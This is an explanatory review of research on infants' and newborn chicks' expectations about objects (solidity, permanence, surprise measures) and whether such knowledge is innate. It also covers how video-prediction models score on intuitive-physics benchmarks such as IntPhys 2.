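Spelke and her colleagues then tried to find out which principles infants have and which they lack. From about two months of age, infants looked longer at impossible events, such as a ball that seemed to fall through a table. *Origins of knowledge* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1992) concluded that early reasoning about objects agrees with continuity and solidity but not with gravity or inertia. *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994) examined inertia further by testing what infants infer about an object that moves freely behind a screen. Six- and ten-month-olds inferred that its path was connected and unobstructed, but four- and six-month-olds gave no sign of expecting it to move smoothly.

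Infants expect objects to be solid before they expect them to follow gravity and inertia. This is a little surprising if innate priors encode whatever has always been true, because gravity and inertia are as old as solid objects. Either evolution gave infants only some of the dependable facts about objects, or infants learn all of them and happen to learn solidity first. In both cases, young infants have an incomplete knowledge of physics and must learn much of the rest from experience.

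### Novelty, familiarity or expectation

Critics of the violation-of-expectation method doubt that expectations explain much of infants' longer looking. Infants look longer at changes in colour, shape, brightness and motion, and a possible event and an impossible one must differ in some visible way. Researchers usually respond by designing the experiment so that the possible event is more visually novel, or the two events are equally novel, as Baillargeon and colleagues did.

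That arrangement is open to the opposite objection, because infants sometimes prefer what is familiar. In an influential model by the psychologists Hunter and Ames, infants who keep seeing the same thing first come to prefer it, then switch to preferring something new after more exposure. The switch comes later for younger infants and for more complicated sights. An infant still taking in the drawbridge's full swing might therefore look longer at the impossible event just because it repeated that swing.

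The original experiment gives two reasons to doubt that a preference for the familiar explains its result. All but one of the 21 infants had met the criterion for habituation, and infants in the control condition saw the same familiar swing without preferring it overall. However, control infants who saw the full swing first did briefly prefer it, as would be expected if some preference for the familiar remained. The model that predicts such a preference has had mixed support. *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* found a preference for novelty after long exposure but no preference for familiar things after short exposure. *ManyBabies 5*, a collaboration between laboratories on six continents, designed a much bigger test of the model with at least 1,280 infants.

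Other measures can help separate the explanations. *Investigating looking and social looking measures* compared how long infants looked at an event with how they looked to other people. Both novelty and violated expectations increased how long infants looked at the event, but only violated expectations affected their social looks. In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) scanned 49 adults while they watched events of the kind used with infants. Early visual areas, which respond to features such as motion and orientation, did not distinguish the unexpected events from the expected ones. Regions involved in deliberate attention did, and so did one region that helps people predict physical events. This is good evidence that, for adults, the events differ in more than how they look, though an infant's brain may handle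 them differently.

### What the studies show together

Infant studies are usually small, so a single result could easily be due to chance. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They included only studies in which the expected event was at least as visually new as the unexpected one. For each study they calculated an expectation effect (how much longer infants looked at the unexpected event than at the expected one) and a novelty effect (how much longer infants looked at the expected event than at the last event before the test).

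| | Expectation effect | Novelty effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in looking time | 2.1 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Ratio of looking times | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Standardized effect size | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Studies with a difference in that direction | 62 of 76 | 49 of 76 |

The two effects were about equally large, but they had different predictors. Infants who lost interest quickly during habituation had a larger novelty effect but not a larger expectation effect. The findings also count against the familiarity explanation, which attributes longer looking at impossible events to unfinished processing of the familiar ones. If that were right, the effect should have been strongest in infants who had not yet habituated. But in the studies that showed every infant a fixed number of trials, infants responded about equally to the unexpected event whether or not they had habituated by the end.

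Kunin and colleagues found some signs that journals had favoured positive results, though only one of the two statistical tests detected this bias. Correcting for it reduced the expectation effect to between 0.17 and 0.23, still reliably above zero. The analysis left out many papers that lacked the necessary figures, including several in which infants had looked longer at expected or familiar events. Most of the included studies were about agents, and they did not include the drawbridge experiment or the 1992 studies. Effect size did not differ between objects and agents. The result therefore supports the method better than it supports any one claim about what infants know.

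An effect of 0.29 is hard to detect in one small study. If that figure is the average difference divided by its spread across infants, the number of infants needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.29² ≈ 93

The 76 studies averaged 25 infants each. Many must have been too small to detect an effect of average size, which is a good reason to distrust any single study's success or failure.

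Infants also differ from one another in ways that don't look like noise. An earlier study found that those who looked longest at a violation of solidity at 11 months tended to look longest at an object without support at 17 months. Lee, Lazaro and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring individual differences in infants’ looking preferences for impossible events*, tested 47 infants and toddlers over Zoom. Those whose parents described them as more curious in everyday life had a stronger preference for looking at impossible events. Temperament and vocabulary did not predict this preference.

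The most careful recent study that failed to find a violation-of-expectation effect measured pupil size instead of looking time. Pupils widen when adults are surprised or thinking hard. In *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025), Michel, Langeloh and colleagues tested whether the same happens in 9- to 10-month-olds across four domains of knowledge: actions, cohesion, number and solidity. The infants saw sequences of three still pictures, and the last picture showed an expected or unexpected outcome for five seconds. In the preregistered analysis, pupil size did not differ between the two outcomes in any domain.

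This result comes from 21 infants. Michel and colleagues tested 65 but excluded most of them, usually because they did not provide enough usable trials in every domain. Many wore caps with electrodes, which may have made them fussy. The researchers had planned to include 30. By the formula above, an effect must be about 0.6, twice the average in the looking studies, for a sample of 21 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

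Michel and colleagues also ran the analysis in 3,058 different ways. They found a significant difference in 205 of these (7%), compared with an average of 151 when they shuffled the labels "expected" and "unexpected" at random, so there may be a very small effect. The same pictures had produced a clear difference in electrical brain activity in a partly overlapping group of infants. It is therefore more likely that pupil size is a poor measure of surprise at this age than that the infants expected nothing, although Michel and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

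### What infants do with a surprise

Expectations can also make learning more efficient by showing a learner where to look for new information. Stahl and Feigenson tested this idea in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (2015), with 110 infants aged 11 months. Some saw an object do something impossible, such as pass through a wall, while others saw a nearly identical event in which the object behaved normally. The infants learned about an object more effectively, and explored it more, if it had done something impossible.

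The infants also explored the toy car in ways that matched the event they had seen. They tended to bang it after it seemed to pass through a wall, and to drop it after it seemed to roll over a gap without falling. Stahl described this to Smithsonian Magazine as "hypothesis testing, like scientists do all the time". Michel and colleagues point out that these infants did not look longer at the impossible events, so exploration can differ even when looking times do not.

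Later work supports the idea that infants want an explanation. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants saw an object go through a wall, then lost interest in exploring it once they saw that the wall had an archway. *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2017) extended the research to older children and to word learning.

If children learn from little data partly because they choose what to explore, their choices must be informative. An object that has just appeared to pass through another solid object is more informative than most objects in a room, because either the infant has missed something or one of its assumptions is wrong. The experiments don't measure how much data this saves over a childhood, though. A learner that explored every surprise would also waste a lot of time. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are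 Linked to Cognitive Capacity* gives the example of the pattern of raindrops, which is always surprising and impossible to learn.

The expectation does not have to be innate for this to work. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment in which balls were drawn, supposedly at random, from boxes that held many colours. Thirteen-month-olds later spent more time reaching into a box that had yielded balls of a single colour than into one that had yielded a mixture. Drawing only one colour was possible but unlikely, and the infants had based their expectation on the contents of the box.

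### How firmly people hold these expectations

An innate prior could be too strong for any realistic amount of evidence to change, or it could be a starting assumption that evidence quickly overrides. *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* (Liu and Xu, 2025) tested this in 12 experiments. Six were about objects, with 209 adults and 96 children aged four to six.

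In the videos about solidity, an object rolled down a ramp and went behind a screen that hid part of a wall. When the screen lifted, the object was on the far side of the wall. In the videos about continuity, an object dropped behind one screen and reappeared behind another. In the videos about contact, an object started moving before the approaching object touched it. Some participants saw four or six such counterexamples to each principle and then predicted what would happen to new objects. Others saw events that obeyed the principles, or never saw the outcomes.

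Adults who had seen no counterexamples expected objects to obey all three principles. After seeing counterexamples, adults mostly predicted that objects would violate them. Children's answers were similar but less consistent, perhaps because some children guessed. Six counterexamples had no more effect than four.

Two of the six experiments also tested situations less similar to the earlier ones, such as horizontal walls after a series of vertical ones. In these tests, the odds of a counterintuitive prediction were about 60% lower than in tests with the same screen or object. Only 33 adults and 12 children both saw counterexamples and took the less similar tests. In the parallel experiments, where agents broke rules such as taking the shortest path to a goal, the odds showed no similar drop. People seem readier to believe that a cartoon character behaves oddly than that walls no longer block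 objects.

Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much four counterexamples can change a viewer's expectations. Suppose a viewer favours solidity by 1,000 to 1, and each counterexample is ten times as probable if the objects in these videos can pass through walls. Four counterexamples multiply the odds of passing through walls by 10,000, so the viewer ends up favouring it by 10 to 1. Someone who began at a million to 1 for solidity would still favour it by 100 to 1. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the participants' expectations about the videos can't have been extremely strong.

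Participants' expectations about real objects may be much stronger. The counterexamples fit both "objects in these videos pass through walls" and "solid objects pass through walls". People who have grown up with films and video games have good reason to prefer the first, and can adopt it without changing what they expect of real objects. When Liu and Xu asked for explanations, only about a third of participants accepted the physical violations at face value. Many others suggested a hidden tunnel or a gap in the wall, and a few adults thought somebody had edited the videos. Participants may have been more cautious about applying the new rule to distant situations because the videos gave them less reason to think it held there.

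The strength of a prior doesn't show whether it is innate or learned. Liu and Xu suggest that the principles may be learned, since people could drop them so easily. But their introduction mentions the assumption that light comes from above, which they treat as innate and which adults quickly adjust when touch contradicts it. Strong confidence doesn't show that a principle is innate either. After thirty years of bumping into walls, an adult could be almost certain that they are solid, even if that belief began as a weak guess.

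Liu and Xu themselves offer the screen as an alternative explanation, and have begun testing with real objects. Their preliminary results suggest that infants, too, can suspend the principles in a real-world setting.

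## Whether early object knowledge is innate or quickly learned

The infants who watched the drawbridge already had a lot of visual experience. A baby who is awake for ten hours a day gets about 1,600 hours of it in roughly the first five months, and often sees people walk behind doors and toys roll under chairs. Even a two-month-old has had about 600 hours.

Experimenters can't keep a human baby in the dark until the day of a test, and newborn babies can do very little that can be measured. *Origins of Knowledge: Insights from Precocial Species* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) recommends studying animals that walk and feed themselves soon after birth, such as chicks. Newly hatched chicks also imprint, becoming attached to the first conspicuous object they see, normally their mother, and trying to stay near it. An experimenter can hatch a chick in darkness, let it imprint on a single object,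 hide the object and see where the chick goes.

In an experiment described by Popular Science (2011), two-thirds of newborn chicks approached a picture of a possible three-dimensional shape rather than an impossible one. Four-month-old infants can also tell such shapes apart.

However, animals can start learning before they hatch. Ducklings prefer the calls of their own species partly because they heard their own calls inside the egg. Controlled rearing prevents an animal from learning what it normally would after hatching, but its abilities on the first day may still depend on what happened in the egg.

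### Four things "innate" can mean

Both sides of this debate accept that evolution gives a learner something to start with. According to Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, nativists think this includes knowledge of particular subjects such as objects and number, while empiricists think it is general-purpose and that the rest comes from experience. It helps to separate four things that evolution could supply:

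- Innate content is a specific expectation, such as that a hidden object still exists.
- Innate architecture is the layout of the learner's connections. An artificial example is the design of a convolutional network.
- An innate learning rule determines how experience changes the connections, for example by linking things that occur close together in time.
- An innate reward makes the learner seek or avoid something, as sweetness does for a baby.

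Imprinting combines an innate reward with learned content, because the chick wants to be near something and experience determines what. Some attractions need even less experience. In an experiment reported in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Newborn Chicks Love Objects That Defy Gravity*, the first things chicks saw were a video of a ball moving up and another of a ball moving down. Most walked towards the rising ball. Their preference doesn't show that they expected balls to rise.

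Only innate content fits what Spelke and her colleagues mean by core knowledge of objects. The other three possibilities could produce the same behaviour within days of hatching, and an architecture or a learning rule would plausibly take up less of the genome than a collection of facts about the world.

### Chicks and hidden objects

Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, raised each chick alone with a small object, on which it imprinted. The chick got used to following the object behind one of two identical screens. In the test, the object disappeared and the chick then chose between two screens that differed in slant, height or width, so that the object could fit better behind one than the other. Chicks consistently chose the screen that could be hiding the object, even if they had never been able to touch or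 peck it.

A chick could not solve this task just by going to the last place it saw the object, because the screens held the clue to its location. The chick had to take account of the object's size as well as its existence. But these chicks had already seen the object go behind screens during training, so the experiment does not show what a chick expects the first time something is hidden.

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) took away that experience too. They hatched chicks in darkness, wore night-vision goggles to carry them to their chambers, and raised each one alone. The only object was a red, three-lobed shape that moved on a monitor. The food was loose grain in transparent troughs, because a heap of grain doesn't keep its shape as an object does.

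Eight chicks spent the first four days in a virtual room where nothing ever went behind anything else. In tests starting on the fifth day, two screens rose from the floor, one on each side of the object, when a chick walked up to it. In the easier trials, the object moved behind one of the screens. In the harder trials, a screen slid in front of the object and carried it back to the side. The object stayed hidden for two minutes while a camera recorded where the chick stood.

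During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen in the easier trials, and seven did so in the harder ones. The preference was weak by the second minute. Each chick completed over 1,300 trials on average.

The second experiment gave eight other chicks evidence about hidden objects. For four of them, the object always came back from behind the screen it had gone behind. For the other four, it always came back from behind the opposite screen, as though it had teleported. The chicks saw thousands of examples in four days. The test used the same events, except that the screens never came down.

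All four chicks in the second group spent more time near the screen where the object had disappeared, as did the four chicks from the normal world. If the second group had learned the pattern and acted on it, they would have spent more time near the opposite screen.

The chicks averaged over 1,600 trials each, which leaves little doubt about how these eight birds behaved. The comparison between the two worlds is less certain, because a modest weakening of the preference could easily go unnoticed in groups of four.

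Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence, the expectation that hidden objects continue to exist, is a core inductive bias. Chicks in the first experiment applied it to a new situation, and chicks in the second failed to learn a regular pattern that conflicted with it. This is the best evidence for innate content in the chick studies, but several other explanations remain possible.

### What else could explain the chicks' choices

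A chick could pass most of these tests by walking to where it last saw the object. This would lead it to the correct screen in the easier trials and to the "natural" screen in both worlds of the second experiment. A chick also had little reason to avoid the wrong screen, because both screens were on the same 19-inch monitor, about 40 centimetres wide. If it waited at the wrong one, it was only a few steps away when the object returned. Some chicks might have learned that the object would switch sides and still not bothered to move.

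The chicks' persistence is hard to explain as a belief. In Liu and Xu's experiments, people mostly predicted that objects would pass through walls after seeing this happen four or six times. Suppose that each return from the opposite screen was 1% more probable if hidden objects switch sides than if they don't. By Bayes' rule, 3,000 returns would multiply the odds of switching by about nine trillion. A chick that weighed this evidence would keep its expectation only if it had started out nearly certain that objects don't switch sides. It seems more likely that the evidence never reached the mechanism that controls where a chick stands.

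The neuroscience blogger Steven Byrnes suggests a possible mechanism in *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* (2024). The brainstem, an evolutionarily old part of the brain, contains a map of the visual field that helps an animal turn towards important sights. Byrnes proposes that this map also marks where there may be something worth approaching, and that the marker moves when the scene moves. If an object disappears behind a screen, the marker stays there, and if the screen then slides away, the marker could slide with it, which would also explain the harder trials. The circuit would not learn from experience, so seeing thousands of teleporting objects would not change it.

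Byrnes calls this a hunch, and also takes seriously the possibility that the bias belongs to a learning system. If the hunch is right, the chicks have innate content only in a narrow sense. Evolution would have built a circuit that works well because hidden objects usually stay put, but the rest of the brain would not necessarily represent that fact. Such a circuit might help a chick find its mother without helping it learn about objects any faster.

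Other evidence suggests that chicks track more than where an object was last visible. Versace and Vallortigara describe an experiment in which chicks saw four objects disappear behind one screen and one behind another, and then saw some move between the screens. The chicks approached the screen that now hid more objects. Going to wherever an object was last visible would not reliably have led them there. Szabó, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022), in *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*, measured how 8-day-old chicks looked at events that violated expectations about whether an object was present. They concluded that chicks can represent an object's absence, which going to an object's last visible location does not require.

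Chicks do not fully understand hidden movement, though. *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on chicken cognition, reports that chicks have more trouble using the direction a ball was moving before it disappeared to work out where it will stop.

### What the chicks could still have learned

Chicks raised in the world without hiding places still had some evidence that unseen objects continue to exist, because they lost sight of the object when they turned away and usually found it again when they turned back. This probably happened less often than it would for a baby, since chicks have sideways-facing eyes and see much more of their surroundings than people do. Chicks in the teleporting world had the same kind of evidence, since the object behaved normally except when it was behind a screen.

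Learning before hatching is another possibility, and the one Wood and colleagues favour. Well before an animal opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous activity pass across its retinas. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. Developing brains also strengthen connections between cells according to the timing of their signals, which favours things that persist over time. An embryo could therefore learn from patterns like those that moving objects will later produce. If a critical period then ended, leaving the connections hard to change, the expectation would resist later evidence.

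On this account, the chick has the expectation at hatching, but its genes need not encode it directly. Evolution supplies the architecture that generates the waves and the rule that learns from them. The expectation still counts as an innate prior because the waves carry no information about the chick's surroundings.

Whatever chicks hatch with also needs a fairly normal visible world to develop properly. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks raised with an object that visibly jumped from place to place had impaired object permanence, while chicks raised with an object that jumped behind a screen did not. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks could recognize objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

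Young chicks and human newborns also respond differently to partly hidden objects. In *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks* (Regolin and Vallortigara, 1995), chicks imprinted on a partly hidden triangle later preferred a complete triangle to a fragmented one, which suggests they had seen the hidden triangle as whole. Slater (1996) reports that human newborns, when tested on whether they saw a partly hidden object as a single thing, did not behave like either these chicks or four-month-old infants. The ability may mature without being learned, as teeth do, or infants may learn it in the first few months. The chick results show that evolution can produce a brain with early knowledge of objects, but they don't show that it did so in people.

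Children who gain sight after being blind from early in life provide a natural version of controlled rearing. Versace and Vallortigara mention some, aged 8 to 16, who were immediately susceptible to two well-known visual illusions in which surrounding lines make equal lengths look unequal. Susceptibility evidently does not require years of seeing, which suggests innate architecture. The finding provides little evidence about innate content, because misjudging a line's length does not require any knowledge of objects.

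### Networks in a chick's world

Empiricists can answer the chick studies by training a network on the same experience and testing whether it learns the same things. This comparison is more controlled than training a model on video from one child's head camera, because experimenters know everything the chick could see.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built on an earlier experiment in which chicks spent their first week with one virtual object that rotated through only 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks recognized the object from 11 new ranges of viewpoint. The researchers rebuilt the chicks' chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual agent through it to collect 80,000 images. They then trained vision transformers on these images. Vision transformers have no built-in assumption that neighbouring parts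 of an image belong together.

The learning rule adjusted the network's weights so that images less than about a third of a second apart had similar internal representations, while images from other times had different ones. An object usually looks a little different from one moment to the next but is still the same object, so this taught the network which changes to ignore. Training used no labels and no artificial changes to the images.

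The transformers then recognized the object from new viewpoints about as well as the chicks had, or better. The comparison favours the network, however, partly because the researchers added a final layer and trained it with labelled pictures of both the familiar and the unfamiliar object, while the chicks received no labels. The network still matched the chicks when the labelled pictures came from only one range of viewpoints, and a version without labels did better than chance.

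The agent also explored more thoroughly than a chick might. It visited random locations throughout the chamber and tilted its head in all directions, whereas a chick spends a lot of time huddled near its companion. The images therefore include views that were available to the chicks but that they may not have seen.

The third advantage is repetition. At 10 images a second, 80,000 images take 2.2 hours to view, but the network went through them 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 images in its first day, assuming it sleeps half the time and its brain learns from a new image every tenth of a second while awake. At that rate, 8 million images would take about 19 days, compared with the chicks' 7. So the network had much less varied data than the chicks but two to three times as many presentations. As with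 rehearsal in the Atari programs, nobody knows how often a chick's brain replays what it has seen. The network isn't obviously less sample-efficient than a chick, which is surprising because models of this kind are known for needing millions of pictures.

### From colour to shape

Recognizing one familiar object is easier than developing a general tendency to sort new objects by shape. The 2025 study tested for that tendency with 16 objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. Pandey and colleagues measured how similar a network's representations were for objects of the same shape (the shape score) and for objects of the same colour (the colour score).

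Untrained transformers grouped the objects almost entirely by colour. After training on 80,000 simulated views from a world with a single rotating object, all but the smallest grouped them by shape. The object had two faces of different shapes and colours, so the transformers had not seen a range of objects from which to learn a general rule about shape.

The researchers then restricted what the agent could see. These are average scores over several runs for a transformer with six layers and for a convolutional network that learned by a similar rule:

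| Training experience | Transformer, shape | Transformer, colour | Convolutional, shape | Convolutional, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Full exploration | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| No head movements | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Jumps between locations | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| No side-to-side movement | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| No movement nearer or further | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
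| Images in random order | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.84 |

With less varied views, the transformer stopped grouping mainly by colour but did not start grouping by shape. The results also varied with model size. A three-layer transformer learned shape without any movement nearer or further, but only 4 of 10 additional models did so, compared with 9 of 10 after full exploration.

The table separates two of the senses of "innate" quite well. The convolutional network did not need the varied views that the transformer needed, so its architecture could replace that experience. Neither network developed shape perception when the images came in random order, so the rule of linking successive images needed continuous experience in both architectures. Chicks also need to see objects moving smoothly to recognize them properly, which is some evidence that they learn by a similar rule.

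### How much help the transformer had

The transformers in the 2025 study had help that those in the 2023 study did not. During training, the researchers blurred some images, cropped all of them, flipped half, turned some grey and shifted the colours of most. This is a routine technique in computer vision called augmentation. But a network that learns to treat a picture and a recoloured copy as the same thing is learning to disregard colour, which helps it on a test of whether it favours shape over colour.

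Pandey and colleagues examined this by training transformers on video from adults' head-mounted cameras, altering the video in one way at a time. Without alterations, the six-layer model scored 0.05 for shape and 0.92 for colour, so training had not produced shape perception. Blurring, cropping and flipping made no useful difference. Shifting the colours gave 0.81 for shape and 0.13 for colour, and turning some images grey gave 0.79 and 0.16.

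This greatly weakens the claim that the networks had no innate help with shape. The colour hint was not enough alone, since the networks with restricted views also had it and failed. But it was essential on the adult video, and the researchers did not run the same test on the chick views.

They reply that a real eye could provide the hint. People see colour mainly in the centre of their vision, so an object loses much of its colour as it moves to the edge. They imitated this by keeping colour only in a small central part of each frame. When the colour region was close to the human size, the six-layer model scored 0.61 for shape and 0.35 for colour. When the region was four times as wide, the model scored 0.02 for shape and 0.98 for colour.

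A more realistic artificial retina, which also blurred the edges of its view and shifted its centre towards motion, gave mixed results. A three-layer model favoured shape in tests with basic or lifelike objects, but scored 0.44 for both shape and colour on the objects from the chick study. All of these retinas imitated human eyes and filtered human video, so the results can't show that a chick's eye has the same effect.

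An eye that removes some of the colour from images is a form of innate architecture. It makes shape the more useful thing to learn, so evolution could give an animal a shape bias this way without giving it any innate knowledge of shapes. The experiment supports that possibility more strongly than it supports learning from experience alone.

### From shape to permanence

The drawbridge experiment and the hidden-object tests with chicks tested object permanence, but neither network study did. A network can represent a cup the same way from every side without representing that the cup still exists inside a closed cupboard. These networks learned to link images up to about 300 milliseconds apart, while the chicks remembered for at least a minute, 200 times as long, which screen hid the object.

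The two worlds that Wood and colleagues built would be a demanding test for a network with memory. In the world where nothing was ever hidden, the training data don't show what happens to hidden objects, so the network's prediction would depend on its inductive bias. In the teleporting world, the object was behind the opposite screen every time, so a network trained to predict each video would probably learn to predict it there. To match the chicks, the network would have to keep favouring the original screen after thousands of examples to the contrary.

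Wood and colleagues suggest a way to build such a network. Developers could first train it on simulated retinal waves, using a learning rule based on the timing of signals, and then make part of it hard to change before it sees any objects. If it behaved like the chicks in both worlds, innate architecture and an innate learning rule would be enough to explain their object permanence. If it still learned to expect the teleporting object, researchers would have reason to take innate content more seriously, or to look for a fixed circuit like the one Byrnes describes.

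## How machines do on tests built from infant knowledge

Researchers can test a network for object permanence by showing it two nearly identical videos. In one, an object passes behind a screen and comes out again, and in the other it never comes out. They then compare the network's prediction error on the two videos, just as the violation-of-expectation method compares infants' looking times.

### Measuring a model's surprise

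A video model receives some frames as context and predicts what comes next. The gap between its prediction and the real continuation counts as its surprise. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, cut each video into overlapping windows, typically of 16 to 32 frames, and had the model predict one part of each window from the rest. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the score for a pair of videos as

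S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

where E is the average prediction error. A positive S counts as correct, so a model that guessed would be correct half the time.

Comparing a model's prediction error across unrelated videos is a poor test of whether it can tell possible events from impossible ones, because a flock of birds is harder to predict than a parked car even though both are possible. IntPhys and its successor IntPhys 2 therefore use sets of four matched videos. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. Two of the videos have a brick obstacle in the way, so the ball can bounce off but can't continue straight. The other two have no obstacle, so the ball can continue straight but can't suddenly change course. A model with higher prediction error whenever the ball changes course would get the pair without the obstacle right and the pair with it wrong.

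*PhiZero* (2026) compares the probability a model assigns to each whole video instead of using prediction error, and counts the more probable video as the possible one.

### From 98% to near chance

V-JEPA, a family of models from Meta, learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. It predicts an internal description of those parts rather than their pixels, so it can leave out unpredictable details such as the flicker of leaves. Nobody built object permanence or solidity into it, yet one version scored 98% on the first IntPhys benchmark. That looked like good evidence that a general-purpose learner can pick up what infants know about physics by watching videos.

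The results on IntPhys 2 were very different:

| Percentage correct | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The conditions favoured the video models, which had to pick the impossible video from a matched pair, while people judged videos one at a time. Bordes and colleagues also ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result on the main set. With 506 pairs in that set, guessing would score within about 4.4 points of 50% 19 times out of 20. V-JEPA 2 scored outside that range and V-JEPA did not, but V-JEPA 2's result is less impressive because it was the best of about a dozen runs.

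Unlike in the first test, every event in IntPhys 2 involves something going out of view, sometimes because the camera turns away. The scenes are also photorealistic and more varied, and objects stay hidden for longer.

Realism and camera movement don't seem to explain the drop. On the easy part of the test, which has plain surroundings and colourful shapes, V-JEPA scored 52% and V-JEPA 2 scored 54%, slightly worse than on the hard part. Both models did a little better with a moving camera than with a fixed one. These subsets are small, but the results make memory the most plausible explanation, and Bordes and colleagues single it out too. A model that handles 16 frames at a time can't detect that an object is missing if the frames showing its disappearance have already left the window. Skipping frames makes the window cover more time, but it also makes motion jerky and harder to predict.

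The human score of 96% also comes from adults. A meta-analysis by Kunin and colleagues found that unexpected events had an average effect of 0.29 on infants' looking. If that number is in standard deviations and the differences follow a bell curve, about 61% of infants look longer at the unexpected event, which is not far above V-JEPA 2's 57.5%. The two percentages measure different things, because tired or distracted babies add noise that a model doesn't. But infants judged by their looking times would also fall well short of the adult score on IntPhys 2.

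More recently, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found somewhat higher scores using probes, small classifiers trained to read information out of a model's internal activity. Probes can find information that a model has but doesn't use in its predictions. Across the video models in that study, the probes classified roughly 55% to 68% of IntPhys 2 videos correctly. Models that generate video did about as well as those that only analyse it. The chatbots that Bordes and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence about current chatbots.

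### Whether the surprise is about the violation

A model could get a pair right for the wrong reason, because a worse prediction in some irrelevant part of the impossible video would also raise its average error. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) makes the related point that benchmark scores alone can't fully separate sensitivity to physics from a general ability to model how videos change over time.

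In November 2026, Xu and Cai checked where the surprise occurs. For each pair of videos, they marked the first frame at which the two differ, and then the patches of the picture where the object is in only one of them. They compared the error in those patches with the error over the whole picture.

They trained a V-JEPA model on video from children's head cameras and tested it early in training on 150 pairs from another benchmark, Physical Concepts:

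| | Local error correct | Local error wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error correct | 47 | 19 |
| Overall error wrong | 24 | 60 |

The two measures disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. Of the 66 pairs that the model got right by the usual measure, it got 19 wrong at the place where the violation happened.

This model performed poorly, though. It got 44% of pairs right by the overall measure and 47% by the local one, so many of its correct answers were probably luck. The two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs both before training and at the end of it, when accuracy was still near 50%. Agreement between the measures therefore doesn't show that a model has learned any physics.

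A more worrying example is a model trained on video from three children, which scored about 80% on tests of continuity by the usual overall measure but 54% by the local one. Anyone who saw only the overall score would have concluded that the model had learned that objects move along connected paths. A much larger V-JEPA model, trained on about two million internet videos, scored higher on the local measure than on the overall one in the same tests, at about 73% compared with 68%.

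Local error can also mislead. In one IntPhys example, three of the four models made larger errors on the possible video, right where the object was. Xu and Cai suspect that a moving object is harder to predict than the empty background it leaves behind, but they haven't tested this. They also give no results for IntPhys 2. Their study is a good reason to distrust a single surprise score, but it doesn't show how much of V-JEPA's 98% came from the violations.

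### Predicting one frame from another

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues at Stanford (2026) trained a network on children's video. Instead of using surprise scores, they had it track motion, judge depth and pick out objects. It did each task "zero-shot", meaning without any training examples of that task.

The network learns from pairs of frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart, each divided into 1,024 square patches. It receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the patches from the second, and predicts the rest of the second. Training adjusts the network Ψ to minimize the average squared error:

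average of ‖f₂ − Ψ(f₁, 10% of f₂)‖²

The first frame, f₁, already shows what everything looks like, so the patches from the second frame, f₂, are useful mainly for showing what has moved. If a patch shows that a mug's handle has shifted left, the network can predict the rest of f₂ by shifting the whole mug left.

After training, Aw and colleagues run the network twice, once on the original input and once with a small change, and compare the two predictions:

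- For motion, they paint a white dot on a point in the first frame. The predictions differ most at the place where that point has moved to.
- For depth, they use simultaneous pictures from a left and a right camera, as if from two eyes, and follow a dot from one to the other. Nearer points shift further.
- For objects, they put one patch of a possible object in a new position and let the network predict the rest of the scene. Whatever moves with the patch belongs to the same object. They hold the corners of the picture still so that the network doesn't interpret the change as camera movement.
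- For physics, they show where a hand has moved to and let the network predict what happens to the things it touches.

The main training set was 868 hours of video from 34 children, most of them between five months and three years old. At ten waking hours a day, that is about three months of experience. These are the results for the version with a billion parameters:

| | Motion accuracy | Depth accuracy | Overlap with true object outlines | Physics accuracy |
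|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot World Model, children's video | 65% | 89% | 0.50 | 95% |
| Zero-shot World Model, 7,000 hours of varied video | 74% | 96% | 0.61 | 100% |
| Best specialized model with labelled training data | 63% | 100% | 0.62 | none |
| V-JEPA 2, children's video | 22% | 68% | 0.37 | 37% |

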